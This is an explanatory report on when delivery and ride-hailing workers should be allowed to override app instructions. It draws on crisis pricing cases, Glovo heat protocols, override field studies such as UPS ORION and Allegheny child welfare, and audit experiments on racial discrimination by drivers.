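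Uber soon found a way to serve both passengers and drivers. Travel Weekly's *Uber apologizes for surge pricing during Sydney hostage crisis* quotes two of its tweets, sent 40 minutes apart. In the first, Uber defended the higher fares as a way to attract drivers. In the second, it announced that trips out of the centre would be free for passengers and that drivers would still get the higher rates.

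Air-raid alerts in Kyiv are public, so a lack of information cannot explain high fares. Finance.ua (2026) reports that Uklon, a Ukrainian ride-hailing company, lists shelling and metro stoppages among the factors that may affect its prices. These events raise fares because they increase demand and keep drivers at home. The passenger's need to reach safety is an unweighted fact. A driver who reaches a family stranded on the wrong bank of the river can see that need, but the price reflects it only as demand.

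In October 2026 the Ukrainian government agreed with Uklon, Uber and two other services to cap fare increases at 75 per cent during alerts and transport stoppages, so a trip that normally costs 200 hryvnias can cost up to 350. The cap continues for at least two hours after a red-level alert, or until transport is running normally again (RBC-Ukraine, 2026).

Uklon had warned that drivers would refuse orders under a cap. This is a serious objection, because drivers take a risk by working during an attack and a cap doesn't pay them for it. Uber's arrangement in Sydney would pay them, but someone has to cover the difference, and in Kyiv they could have to do so night after night. Two days after the agreement, Regionews.UA (2026) reported that fares had risen again during alerts. This alone does not show that anyone broke the agreement, which still allows a substantial increase.

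### Heat and rain

Glovo's Italian pay system did take account of the heat in the summer of 2025, paying couriers bonuses of 2 to 8 per cent depending on the temperature (Kazmin and Ricozzi, 2025, *Glovo pauses ‘heat bonuses’ for Italian food delivery workers after backlash*). Unions argued that this encouraged couriers to take risks, and Glovo suspended the scheme. The bonus came to only a few cents per delivery (Pollina, 2025, *Italy*). That may be too little to tempt many people out into the heat, but it is also very little compensation for the danger.

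This scheme took temperature into account, but in a way that favoured more deliveries. It did not record the courier's condition, and only he knew whether he felt dizzy or had run out of water. Reuters' *Italy* (2025) reported that a week after the suspension, a Milan judge ordered Glovo's Italian arm to discuss heat risks with unions, which at least gives the company a chance to hear what couriers know.

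In Barcelona the following summer, the company had information about the heat and a rule for responding to it. On 8 July 2026 a red heat alert was in force from noon to 6 pm, and temperatures reached 40 degrees, according to Público's *Inspecció de Treball abre un expediente sancionador a Glovo* (2026). Glovo kept its couriers working. Catalan News' *Labor Inspectorate proposes fine for Glovo for keeping couriers on streets* (2026) reports, from evidence supplied by a union, that Glovo's internal protocol called for suspending the service at the highest alert level. The labour inspectorate has proposed a penalty. The case was still open in September, and Glovo declined to comment because it had not yet received notice of the sanction. Couriers on the street could feel that it was too hot to work. If the inspectorate is right, Glovo gave the heat no weight in practice, despite its protocol.

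Workers may also have to prove what the company could look up. In ElHuffPost's *Carlos Correa, repartidor de Glovo en Madrid* (2026), a courier says he has to send screenshots to show that it is 38 degrees and he is roasting. The company could have got the temperature from any weather service, but only Correa could report how hot he felt. Couriers who know the heat is dangerous may still be unable to avoid it. *AI Runs the Global Gig Economy. Governments Must Respond* (2026), which draws on Human Rights Watch interviews, describes couriers in Gulf countries who cycled in extreme heat because they felt they could not afford to refuse orders.

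Catalan inspectors have since demanded heavy-rain protocols from Glovo, Uber Eats and Amazon, according to Barna News' *Labour probes delivery firms' rain safety rules* (2026). Written protocols are useful, but they are developed one hazard at a time. Couriers have to be able to stop on their own judgement when they face a hazard that no protocol covers yet.

### How to collect such facts before writing rules

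Newspapers mostly report cases that ended in death or public anger. A company, union or regulator that wants to know about ordinary cases has to look for them, and each available method misses something.

**Critical-incident interviews** ask workers about particular events instead of their general opinions. The psychologist John Flanagan developed the technique from wartime studies of American aircrews. An interviewer might ask a driver about the last time the app gave an instruction that seemed wrong, including what the driver noticed, what the screen showed, what the driver did and what the consequences were. Asking whether anyone at the company could have known the same thing also helps to classify the fact.

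People remember dramatic events better than dull ones, and they may hide departures that broke the rules. An interviewer from outside the company who promises confidentiality will hear more. Former workers belong in the sample too, because those who had the worst problems may have left or lost their accounts. Interviews still cannot reveal what a worker never noticed, such as a safer street that the app did not suggest.

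**Ride-alongs** can catch some of those things because an observer has not yet learned to ignore them. But observers usually miss rare events. If drivers meet a certain kind of emergency once in 2,000 jobs and complete 12 jobs per shift, an observer would wait about 167 shifts, on average, to see one. Drivers may also behave more cautiously with an observer in the car.

**Reviews of cancelled or late jobs** cover far more work. The reviewer reads the reason codes and the messages to support staff, then contacts the workers. These reviews miss the courier who rode past the injured man and delivered on time, the outcome that should worry a reviewer most. Reviewers have some chance of finding such cases if they also ask the same questions about a random sample of punctual jobs.

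The records may also no longer exist. LaPresse (2026) reported in January that Glovo had told a Milan court it had deleted its data on riders' shifts on its privacy officer's instructions. The company could no longer produce the documents the judge had requested. Anyone planning a review should agree in advance which records the company will keep, and for how long.

**Comparing planned with actual routes** can reveal facts nobody thought to report. If many couriers leave the suggested route at the same underpass after dark, something is probably wrong there. The map doesn't show why they turned off, so someone still has to ask them. It also misses couriers who disliked the underpass but used it anyway. Older data may not allow the comparison. Glovo stored only the start and end of each trip in 2017, and Garante Privacy dates the first records of riders' actual paths to October 2018. Statistical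 tests of human overrides address the separate question of whether the detours improved matters.

It makes sense to start with the route data and late jobs, because they show which workers to interview and which streets to visit.

### Whether better sensors would make discretion unnecessary

Workers need discretion partly because they notice things that software doesn't detect. If software will soon detect the same things, a company could reasonably prefer to let it decide, and might also get more consistent decisions.

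Software can already detect a lot. Multimodal models, which process images and sound as well as text, can describe what a camera shows, read a handwritten "road closed" sign and hold a spoken conversation. Phones can detect a probable crash from sudden movement. The glasses that Amazon is developing for its drivers have a camera, and a model connected to a similar camera could probably detect blood on a man's face. Dawn's *Wristbands with sensors and early starts* (2026) describes a Barcelona gardener whose wristband measures his body temperature and sounds an alarm if he gets dangerously hot.

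These systems can supply many unrecorded facts and help with the other kinds. A language model that read a note about Galassi's death could have held back the standard message, if the company had given it that job. A voice assistant can ask a passenger what is wrong, and current models can reason about situations their designers did not foresee.

A camera still shows only what is in front of it, and a frightened passenger may tell a driver something she would not say to a recording device. But these limits are likely to shrink, so a case for discretion that rests on them alone will get weaker.

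The stronger case rests on incidents where the facts were already available. One useful test of an incident is whether the instruction would have changed if the people running the system had known what the worker knew. In the London Bridge attack it would have, because Uber suspended surge pricing once it heard, so the problem was missing information. In Barcelona the alert was public and couriers kept working. In Kyiv everyone knew about the air raids, and fares rose because of them. More data would not have helped in either city, because the problem was what the companies chose to act on.

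Workers can also lack the authority to stop when conditions are dangerous. During the Illinois tornadoes of December 2021, a dispatcher who knew of the warnings told an Amazon driver to keep delivering. In the Gulf, couriers knew that the heat was dangerous but could not afford to act on it. The Barcelona gardener's wristband is useful because he can stop work and find shade when it sounds. A courier who loses pay by stopping could get much less from the same wristband.

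A company could also close these gaps by giving heat or injury a large weight in the objective and authorising a model to halt deliveries. That might protect couriers better than discretion does, since no courier would have to risk a penalty by stopping first. But even with better sensors, the company would have to decide to do this. Workers would still need a way to stop in cases that the weights do not fit.

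### The privacy cost of closing information gaps

Better sensing means watching workers more closely. Italy's data protection authority, Garante Privacy, fined Foodinho €5 million. According to Eurofound (2024), the violations included collecting couriers' location data when they were not working and sharing it with third parties. Until August 2023, the GPS could run even when a courier had not opened the app, according to Garante Privacy. A wristband adds data about the worker's health, and a camera also films bystanders who have not agreed to it.

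Companies can also use safety data for discipline. When a sensor detects a long stop, the company could check whether the courier is hurt, or it could lower the courier's score. Privacy International's *Transparency and explainability for algorithmic decisions at work* recommends a public register of the algorithms that manage workers, with the source and importance of each input. It also recommends that these algorithms use only strictly necessary data, and none collected outside work.

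A designer can often get the missing fact with less surveillance. A wristband can warn its wearer without sending any readings to the employer. A courier can press a button marked "stopped for an emergency" to tell the platform what it needs to know about the injured man, without anyone filming him. A few couriers will misuse the button, but catching them by constant filming would expose every courier and everyone they pass.

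## Decide which instructions workers may override

An emergency button in a courier's app is of little use until the platform decides what it does. It could stop the countdown, cancel the order, or message someone who can do either. Each gives the courier a different kind of authority, and the platform can grant one without the others.

### Five forms of authority

Workers may have authority to choose among options or to change, refuse, delay or escalate an instruction. Only changing an instruction is strictly an override, but workers need the other kinds of authority too. A driver or courier may have just a few seconds to use them.

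| Form of authority | Example | What it needs to work within seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing among options | The app offers two routes, and the driver takes the one that avoids the underpass. | Both routes on the screen before the turning, with differences the driver can read at a glance |
| Changing an instruction | A driver sees water on the road and takes a street the app did not suggest. | Software that accepts the new route and plans from there, instead of repeating the old instruction |
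| Refusing | A driver turns down a passenger who is making threats. | One tap or spoken word, no explanation until later, and a way to pass the job on |
| Delaying | The courier stops to help the man on the kerb. | A pause that takes effect at once, extends the deadline and tells the customer |
| Escalating | A courier finds nobody at home and asks whether to leave medicine with a neighbour. | A person who answers quickly and can decide, and a rule for what the courier may do if nobody answers |

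Choosing among options is the weakest form of discretion, because the designers wrote the list and the right option may not be on it. Refusing is easiest before the job starts. Once a courier has collected the food, someone has to deliver it or pay for it, so the platform needs a procedure for abandoned orders. The courier who finds the injured man mainly needs to be able to deliver late, since only the deadline is wrong.

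Escalation is usually the slowest option. A four-minute wait for a support worker does little harm when a driver is unsure where to leave a parcel. But a driver travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 14 metres every second and cannot wait for permission to avoid a flooded underpass. For hazards like this, drivers must be able to act first and report afterwards.

### A test for granting permission

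When a platform permits a particular kind of departure from its instructions, workers will sometimes use the permission well and sometimes badly. Let q be the probability that such a departure is justified, B its benefit when it is justified, and H its harm when it is not. The average gain per departure is then qB − (1 − q)H. If the platform forbids these departures and workers obey, the gain is zero. Permitting them is therefore better than forbidding them when qB > (1 − q)H, or equivalently when q > H/(B + H).

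Suppose drivers may leave the route to avoid a possible injury. A justified departure prevents $10,000 of harm and an unjustified one wastes $50. The company comes out ahead on average if more than 50/10,050, or about 0.5 per cent, of departures are justified, so it should permit them even if 199 out of every 200 are false alarms.

Suppose drivers want to reorder their stops for convenience. If a good change gains the company $2 and a bad one loses it $3, the company benefits from allowing changes only when more than 60 per cent of them are good. If only half are good, 100 changes gain $100 and lose $150, and the company would do better to forbid them.

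These numbers are invented, but $50 is a generous allowance for a short, unnecessary stop. Holland, Levis and colleagues (2017), in *UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes*, report that one unproductive minute per driver per day would cost the parcel company UPS $15 million a year. UPS had 55,000 US drivers working about 250 days a year, so each minute cost a little over $1 and a ten-minute stop about $11. The remaining $39 could cover a refund.

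The test can also show when to require approval first. If a supervisor always recognises a justified departure but takes so long to answer that a share d of the benefit is lost, immediate permission is better when qdB is greater than (1 − q)H. In the injury case, if 10 per cent of departures are justified, immediate permission is better once the delay loses more than 4.5 per cent of the benefit. In the reordering case, with half of the changes justified, asking is at least as good as immediate permission however long the delay. But the supervisor's time would probably cost more than the $2 at stake, so the company may as well forbid the changes or improve the route.

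The share of justified pauses, q, depends partly on the policy. If couriers can pause without penalty, some will pause for a cigarette, and q will fall. But it would have to fall a very long way, to below 0.5 per cent, before the company had a reason to remove the button.

### What the test leaves out

The test adds up gains and losses, so a large enough cost to the company can outweigh an injury to the driver. If any detour would ruin $1 million of cargo, even a justified one would cost far more than the $10,000 injury it prevented, so under the test drivers would have to stay on the route however likely they were to be hurt. Most people would say that drivers have a right to refuse that risk whatever the cargo, and some laws protect workers who refuse. A company should first decide which rights of this kind workers have, then use the test for the remaining decisions.

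Who bears the harm also matters. A driver who mounts the pavement saves time but puts pedestrians at risk. When an emergency dispatcher sends an ambulance to a different patient, or a driver avoids a neighbourhood out of prejudice, somebody else has to wait. A company that counts only its own losses will get H wrong in all of these cases, and B too if it places no value on helping a stranger.

Even a company that counts everyone will be guessing at the values. The guesses matter less in the injury case, where reducing B from $10,000 to $1,000 raises the threshold only to about 5 per cent. In the reordering case, reducing H from $3 to $1 lowers the threshold from 60 to 33 per cent, which could reverse the decision. It makes sense to try several plausible values before forbidding an override, and to spend money on measuring q only where they lead to different decisions.

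### When overrides helped and when they hurt

Studies of several other jobs have found that people override software poorly on average, but the results vary a lot with the reason for the override.

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports an experiment by a retailer of replacement car parts whose merchants could override a data-driven tool. Their overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 per cent overall, but raised it for products in the growth stage of their life cycle and lowered it for mature and declining ones.

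This is probably because the tool had less sales history for the growing products, which made the merchants' own knowledge more valuable. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a researcher's summary of work at another large retailer, is consistent with this explanation. Managers there improved forecasts by selectively overriding the model when historical data were limited or conditions were uncertain, but they did harm when stakeholder pressure or badly designed incentives influenced them.

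Workers also depart from instructions that are hard to follow. Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription*, studied warehouse workers at the Chinese company Alibaba, where software chose the box for each order and the sequence for packing it. Workers departed from these instructions for 5.8 per cent of packages, and packing took longer as a result. Some had information that gave them a better solution than the software's. Others were unable or unwilling to carry out a complicated instruction exactly, and often took a bigger box.

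The researchers then built an algorithm that predicted when workers would switch to a larger box and adjusted the instruction beforehand. In a large field experiment, they randomly assigned orders to the new algorithm or the original one. Among the packages the new algorithm targeted, switching fell from 29.5 to 23.8 per cent, and average packing time fell by 4.5 per cent. The experiment shows that a company can treat frequent departures from an instruction as evidence that the instruction is bad and improve it, which may work better than disciplining the people who ignore it. It did not test whether Alibaba should allow departures.

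Even workers with useful information may not give it the right weight. Suppose an app predicts a 20-minute trip and the courier expects 30. The courier's estimate is probably close to the truth if they have just seen that a bridge is closed, but the app's is probably better if they are only guessing. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2025), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, found that people tend to settle on something like 25 in both situations. In their online experiment, participants predicted demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help. Participants tended to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using the same weights whether or not they had information the algorithm lacked. This increased prediction error by 20 to 61 per cent.

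Telling participants which factors the algorithm used reduced error by 25 per cent, even when its workings stayed hidden. In another experiment, encouraging participants to depart from the algorithm only because of information that only they had reduced error by 34 per cent. A navigation app could apply both ideas by showing when it last received road-closure data and asking the driver whether anything has changed since. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* similarly proposes asking forecasters how far the algorithm should adjust its forecast for information it does not use. In the paper's theoretical models, random human error does less damage when forecasters answer this question than when they give a whole new forecast.

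The opposite mistake is to count the same information twice. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, model a person who has private information, receives an AI recommendation and may combine the two badly. One problem they address is correlation neglect, or treating signals as independent when they overlap. For example, a driver who hears about a traffic jam on the radio may take the app's detour as separate confirmation, even though both are based on the same road sensor. In their model, the value of AI help depends partly on how much it adds to what the person already knows.

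### Child-welfare staff and incorrect scores

The override study closest to a moral decision comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county introduced software that used administrative records to give most cases a risk score from 1 to 20. If the score for the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home was 18 or higher, staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

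A technical fault made the software show some incorrect scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with staff decisions in 11,802 cases. Staff investigated 66 per cent of all cases marked for mandatory investigation, but only 57 per cent of those marked by mistake. They were therefore more willing to seek an override when the software was wrong, even though this required an extra step.

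Staff did even better when the displayed score was too low. Among cases with displayed scores from 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose risk was underestimated and around 30 per cent of the others. After these investigations, the county opened a case or provided services for more than half of the underestimated group and 15 per cent of the rest, so staff had evidently noticed real signs of need.

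The county had given them the means to do this. They heard the call, could look up the correct records behind the score, and had learned to make these decisions before the software was introduced. De-Arteaga and colleagues question whether people trained only with the software would do as well. Their study was retrospective, so it cannot show which of these conditions mattered.

The software in this study had no access to what was said on the call. A current language model could both read a transcript and search the records, which would reduce the staff's advantage. Staff would still need a way to correct the model when its records were wrong, which is easier if they can see those records.

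One proposal for newer systems is to give people only the uncertain cases. In research on fact-checking, Agarwal and Moehring (2025) found that people gave too little weight to confident AI predictions, mainly because they overestimated the precision of their own information. The best policy was to automate cases where the AI was confident and leave the rest to people. This could work for many routine dispatch decisions. But a route planner may be confident only because it has no information about a flood ahead, so drivers need to be able to override even confident instructions.

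### What UPS learned from its drivers

UPS had taught drivers to follow a regular sequence of streets and adjust it using their own judgement. The first algorithm its engineers developed for the routing system ORION (On-Road Integrated Optimization and Navigation) searched for low-cost routes that met promised delivery times. The engineers tried these routes in a car for several months and concluded that drivers could not use them.

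The first algorithm's routes varied too much from day to day and ignored how workers had loaded the van. Some of the map data were also wrong. Drivers who followed a regular pattern could avoid being near a school when the children came out, but the algorithm did not preserve this morally important benefit. UPS had few written rules for what made a good route, so Holland's team had to work out many of the rules by building routes by hand.

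The second version limited how far a stop could move from its usual place in the sequence. It also added penalties for left turns and for zigzagging across busy streets, because both make accidents more likely. The engineers had turned some of the drivers' practical knowledge into weights in the software's objective, so drivers no longer had to override the route to avoid those dangers.

By the end of 2015, this version had saved UPS $320 million, against a total cost of $295 million, and its adjustments to the usual route were better on average than drivers' own. But Holland and colleagues, who all worked for UPS, acknowledge that some drivers could do better than ORION and that the algorithm missed things a person would easily notice.

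Drivers also complained about ORION's instructions. *Meet ORION*, published by TDU, a reform group within the Teamsters union, describes instructions to drive the wrong way down one-way streets and to deliver to both sides of a divided road that drivers could not cross. It also predicts that ORION will never be able to account for weather, traffic or closed roads.

In 2016 UPS still encouraged drivers to change the order of their stops when they saw a better one, according to Transport Topics' *UPS Routing Program ORION Helps Drivers Trim Miles, Reduce Costs*. A driver who was running early, for example, might make an extra stop nearby. ORION could not respond to the change because it did not revise the route after the driver left in the morning.

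UPS has since announced a feature that updates directions during a route as conditions and commitments change. This addresses part of TDU's complaint. The feature lets the software plan around a driver's decision, but the software can also undo that decision a minute later. If a driver leaves a road because it is flooded, the next update must not send the van back there, so the software has to record which road the driver rejected and for how long.

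Workers also need to be able to override an instruction without being punished for it. *UPS National Master TA Highlights* (2023), the Teamsters' summary of their agreement with UPS that year, says the company may not discipline anyone solely on the basis of technology. Under that rule, UPS could not punish a driver solely because a record showed the driver leaving the route.

### Learning from routes, good and bad

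In 2021, Amazon and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology invited researchers to compete at learning from drivers' route choices. *Learning from Drivers to Tackle the Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (2022) explains that Amazon's drivers often departed from its planned routes, and that the organisers gave teams the stop sequences experienced drivers had followed. Teams then had to predict the order in which drivers had made their stops on 3,072 routes they had not seen, so the shortest route did not necessarily score best.

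Researchers could not tell from the contest whether the drivers' changes were improvements. *Constrained Local Search for Last-Mile Routing* (2021) notes that drivers had started from Amazon's computed routes and adjusted them, but Amazon did not release the computed versions, so researchers could not separate the drivers' choices from the software's.

*An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models* (2026) used the same data and found that drivers tended to group stops by zone and work through the zones in an organised way, even when another order would have cut travel time. A model that learned rules for this grouping and ordering predicted new routes better than one that learned only travel costs between places. Working zone by zone may save drivers from searching the van or parking again, but the sequences alone don't show why drivers do it.

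A model trained on drivers' habits can make many small overrides unnecessary. But it learns what drivers usually do, and a stop for an injured man is too rare to become a habit. It will also learn drivers' bad habits, including any prejudice in where they choose to go.

*Human Agency in Last Mile Delivery* (Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul, 2025) found evidence that some of those habits waste time. It analysed 1.4 million package deliveries in Shanghai over six months, comparing the order in which couriers made their stops with the fastest order, calculated from predicted travel times. The couriers' sequences had predicted travel times 91 per cent longer on average, with a median of 54 per cent. Couriers were drawn to the nearest stop even when going there first made the whole route longer, especially in rush hour or with many packages left. Inexperienced couriers lost the most time.

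Actual travel times were also much longer than predicted. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul take this as a sign that couriers did not have better information about traffic than the algorithm, which is plausible for most trips. But the researchers did not know what navigation tools the couriers had, so some of these "deviations" may have followed an app's instructions. Couriers could also take breaks, and a stop to help somebody would probably have appeared in the data as a slow journey.

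Experience can make drivers resist good advice as well as bad. *Algorithm Aversion*, a field study on a large ride-hailing platform, found that drivers were less likely to follow recommendations about where to go when these conflicted with their own experience of the same place and time, or with what other drivers were doing. Copying other drivers is often a poor reason to ignore an app, but it is a very good reason when they are all turning back from the same bridge.

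Some departures from instructions are dishonest. *Don't Fake It If You Can't Make It* (Arora and colleagues, 2026) examines misconduct at a parcel company whose drivers choose their own delivery sequence and record in an app whether each attempt succeeded. Drivers sometimes reported failed deliveries they had never attempted. According to Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul's summary of a 2024 version of the paper, one reason was that the customer was unlikely to complain. A company can reasonably check for false reports, but it should weigh the harm they do against the benefit of the specific permission, because one driver's lie about a delivery is a weak reason to stop others from avoiding a flood.

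### Why commercial accuracy is an imperfect guide to moral judgement

Most of these studies judge an override by profit, packing time, forecast error or travel time. A courier who stops to help the injured man makes a good decision but has a worse travel time. If the company uses travel time to estimate q, it will count the stop as a mistake.

Averages can hide the value of rare but important overrides. Suppose drivers leave the planned route 1,000 times in a month, 990 times for convenience and 10 times to avoid an injury. A report on travel times might show 1,000 delays but not the 10 avoided injuries, and a manager who read it could easily conclude that drivers should always obey the app.

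Rare software errors can also cost far more than one would expect from an average. *Believing in Analytics*, by Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, mentions a textbook that automated pricing listed at $23 million. It also mentions another system that priced thousands of products at a penny, costing some small sellers up to £100,000. Almost anyone who had seen those prices could have corrected them, including merchants whose ordinary overrides lost money.

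Skill at one kind of judgement is a poor predictor of skill at another. A merchant who is bad at forecasting sales of brake pads may still be able to see that a man is bleeding. But people often get no feedback on their moral judgements, whereas a merchant can compare a forecast with actual sales. A driver who avoids a dark street because a stranger looked threatening never learns whether there was any danger, and may become more confident in a suspicion that was wrong.

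The Allegheny study comes closer to moral judgement because children's safety was at stake, but its measures were also imperfect. A recalculated risk score is only a prediction, and a decision to provide services reflects a social worker's opinion after a visit. A company could assess overrides in a similar way by having people review a sample of cases, with the worker's account and any photographs or messages from the time. Reviewers should judge each decision on what the worker knew when making it, since a sensible detour may turn out to have been unnecessary.

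Evidence that workers are bad at overriding one kind of instruction doesn't justify enforcing every instruction, though companies may prefer to. Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs* reports that Amazon planned stricter enforcement after managers bypassed software that directed staffing. Some managers said the software had recommended cutting staff after a brief slowdown or had moved workers away from urgent areas. Some of the managers' overrides may well have been worse than the software's choices, and Amazon has good reason to measure that. If a delivery company finds that its drivers are bad at reordering stops, it can restrict those changes and still let every driver stop for an injured person or leave a dangerous road without asking first.

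## Guard against prejudice in workers' choices

The strongest reason for giving workers less discretion is that they can use it in a prejudiced way. A driver who is free to bend a rule to help an injured person can also bend it only for people he likes the look of, and usually no record will show whom he passed by. Field experiments give some idea of the size of the problem, because drivers in them make real decisions without knowing that researchers are recording their choices.

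### Free rides in Brisbane

Mujcic and Frijters (2013), in *Still Not Allowed on the Bus*, used bus drivers' decisions about free rides to measure both kindness and prejudice. Between May 2011 and June 2012, 29 testers boarded buses in Brisbane, Australia, with an empty travel card. When the card reader flashed red, the tester told the driver that he or she had no money but needed to get to a station about two kilometres away. The driver then had a few seconds to decide whether to let the tester ride.

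According to Mujcic and Frijters, the drivers' employment agreement forbade free rides for adults. The rule may have been looser in practice. UNSW's *Bus driver research by UQ’s Frijters and Mujcic deserves publication* (2015) relays an economist's argument that, after the 2003 murder of Daniel Morcombe, drivers had instructions to use their judgement about requests for free rides.

Drivers granted 64 per cent of the 1,552 requests. They granted more when the need was greater, letting on 87 per cent of testers in the rain and 62 per cent in sunshine, although the difference shrank to about 5 percentage points once the researchers accounted for other factors. But their decisions also depended heavily on who was asking. The table shows the percentage of requests that drivers granted.

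| Tester | Casual clothes | Business suit | Army uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 72 | 93 | 97 |
| Asian (mainly Chinese) | 73 | 69 | 90 |
| Indian | 51 | 83 | 93 |
| Black | 36 | 67 | 77 |

A black tester had to wear a suit and carry a briefcase to do about as well as a white tester in a T-shirt. If anything, a suit suggests that someone could have paid.

The number of trials makes the experiment look more precise than it is. Only five of the testers were black and only six were white, so part of the gap between the two groups could reflect how these individuals came across. Mujcic and Frijters gave all the testers the same script, sent assistants to watch some of the encounters, and had 40 people rate photographs of the testers for attractiveness, aggressiveness and trustworthiness. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for these ratings.

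Mujcic and Frijters have changed their explanation of why drivers favoured some passengers. Their 2013 paper argued that drivers favoured people who seemed to belong to their own group, and reported weak evidence that they preferred their own ethnicity. The final version was *The Colour of a Free Ride* (Mujcic and Frijters, 2021). In a later Warwick Business School article, *The hidden cost of discrimination*, Mujcic says that drivers did not prefer their own ethnicity and that drivers of every ethnicity favoured white passengers. He thinks they probably used skin colour to guess whether the passenger was telling the truth.

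If drivers are guessing whether passengers are honest, a designer might help by giving them better information, such as a card reader message that the passenger has paid for hundreds of earlier trips. This would not help a visitor with a new card, and it would help little if the cause is dislike. Time pressure could matter too, since a driver with only seconds to decide has little besides appearance to go on. The experiment did not vary the time available, but a platform that puts a countdown on every decision should consider the possibility.

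Drivers were not fairer when more passengers were watching. On fuller buses, they were less likely to give black and Indian testers a ride and more likely to give white testers one, possibly because most of the other passengers were white.

A bus company could forbid free rides altogether, an option Mujcic calls heavy-handed. Out of 100 casually dressed testers from each group, a ban would take rides from 72 white testers and 36 black ones. It would treat everyone equally but leave everyone worse off, including the black passengers it was meant to protect. The company could achieve the same equality by letting anyone with an empty card ride and pay later. This also removes the driver's discretion, but in the passenger's favour. However, it requires someone to anticipate the situation.

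### Taxis and apps

Ride-hailing apps took several decisions away from drivers, so they offer a partial test of whether less discretion means less discrimination. In *Racial discrimination in transportation network companies*, Ge, Knittel and colleagues (2020) sent passengers on nearly 1,000 Uber and Lyft rides over controlled routes in Boston. Drivers cancelled on about 10 per cent of passengers with African American-sounding names and about 5 per cent of those with white-sounding names. The researchers found no racial difference in waiting times in Boston, but an earlier audit in Seattle found that black passengers waited longer for Uber.

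These figures show that prejudice persisted after the move to apps, but not whether apps were better or worse than taxis. Transport researcher Anne Brown compared the two in Los Angeles. In Transfers Magazine's *The Equalizer*, Brown describes sending 18 students to hail more than 1,700 rides at two locations over nine weeks in late 2017. The students were similar in age, dressed plainly and had good passenger ratings.

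Black students waited 10 minutes 30 seconds longer than white students for a taxi, 64 seconds longer for Lyft and 52 seconds longer for Uber. More than a quarter of black students' taxi requests ended in a cancellation, compared with about 15 per cent of white students'. On the apps the gap was about 4 percentage points, and for Lyft it was small enough to be due to chance. The driver's race made no difference, so a company probably cannot solve the problem just by hiring a more diverse workforce.

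Dispatchers may have caused part of the taxi gap, since the students phoned for taxis and could not see who had turned them down. Taxi drivers also began to recognise the two locations and wait nearby, which probably made the taxi service look better than it was.

Brown's audit cannot show which feature made the apps fairer, because they changed several things at once. They matched passengers with nearby drivers automatically, took payment before any dispute over it could arise, and kept ratings and records of both drivers and passengers. Lyft showed drivers the passenger's name and photograph before they accepted, while Uber showed only a rating at that stage, yet the racial gaps in waiting time were almost the same. This suggests that the main cause was something the apps share rather than hiding the passenger's identity, but the evidence is weak because the companies also differ in other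 ways.

Automatic replacement is the most likely explanation. When an Uber or Lyft driver cancelled, the app found another one, and only four of the 1,271 requests failed to end in a ride. A passenger whose taxi never came had to start again. The apps therefore reduced the harm that one prejudiced driver could do, even when they did not change the driver's behaviour.

### What happened when platforms hid names

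Platforms later removed information about race and gender from the request that drivers see. In *When Transparency Fails*, Mejia and Parker tested what happened after this change by varying passengers' names and profile pictures. *New research finds racial bias in rideshare platforms* (2020) reports that the experiment ran in Washington, D.C., in October and November 2018. Blavity's *Black and LGBTQ communities are more likely to have their rideshares declined* reports that it included 3,200 connections with drivers.

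When the platform hid passengers' details until drivers accepted a request, Mejia and Parker found no remaining bias in which requests drivers accepted. But some drivers cancelled after seeing the details. They cancelled on 8 per cent of passengers from under-represented racial groups and 3 per cent of white passengers, according to JBHE's *University Study Finding Persisting Racial Bias by Ridesharing Drivers*. Drivers also cancelled more often on passengers whose photographs had a rainbow filter, suggesting support for LGBT people. The researchers found no bias by gender.

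Automatic replacement makes such a gap look small on average. Suppose each cancellation delays a passenger by five minutes and each new driver is equally likely to cancel. The average delay is about 26 seconds at a cancellation rate of 8 per cent and about 9 seconds at 3 per cent, a difference of 17 seconds that nobody would notice. But these averages combine most passengers, who have no delay, with a few who wait at least five minutes longer. That wait could matter a great deal to a woman trying to get away from a violent former partner.

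A platform could go further and hide the passenger's name and photograph until the car arrives, using a code to match passenger and driver. Drivers would lose a way to check who is getting into the car, and a driver determined to refuse someone could still drive off. Higher pay might also help. Mejia and Parker found that drivers cancelled on non-white passengers less often at peak times, when drivers earn more, but they found no such improvement for passengers who signalled LGBT support.

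None of this stops drivers from avoiding whole neighbourhoods. *The Supply Side of Discrimination*, a study of where Boston taxi drivers chose to work, reports that the discrimination it measured declined as drivers gained experience, and attributes most of it to uncertainty about earnings. If that is right, showing drivers the fare before they accept a trip may reduce discrimination, but showing the destination could increase it again. A platform could show the fare, the distance and any known hazards without naming the district, though experienced drivers will often be able to guess it.

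### Wider discretion to help than to refuse

Hiding a passenger's identity can't prevent prejudice in a case like the injured man on the kerb, because the courier has to see him to know that he is hurt. A platform has to decide whether letting workers give this kind of help unequally is better than having them give none.

Uneven help is usually better than none. If couriers stop for some injured people and not others, those they pass are no worse off than if the platform forbade stopping. But a passenger whom a driver turns away loses a service that the platform offers to everyone. So workers should have wide discretion to add help, such as waiting at a door or delivering late, and much narrower discretion to withhold the ordinary service.

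The Brisbane experiment suggests an objection, which is that the difference between withholding a favour and refusing a service depends partly on how often other people get the same thing. When drivers let 72 per cent of white passengers ride free, a free ride is close to the ordinary service for them, and a black passenger left at the stop has reason to feel that the driver refused him that service. A company can deal with this by watching for favours that become routine and turning them into rules that cover everybody.

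Helping one person can also leave another worse off. A courier who stops for ten minutes to help someone makes a customer wait for dinner, which is easy to justify. But an ambulance dispatcher who sends the nearest crew to one patient denies it to another, so the case for wide discretion to help does not apply to that job.

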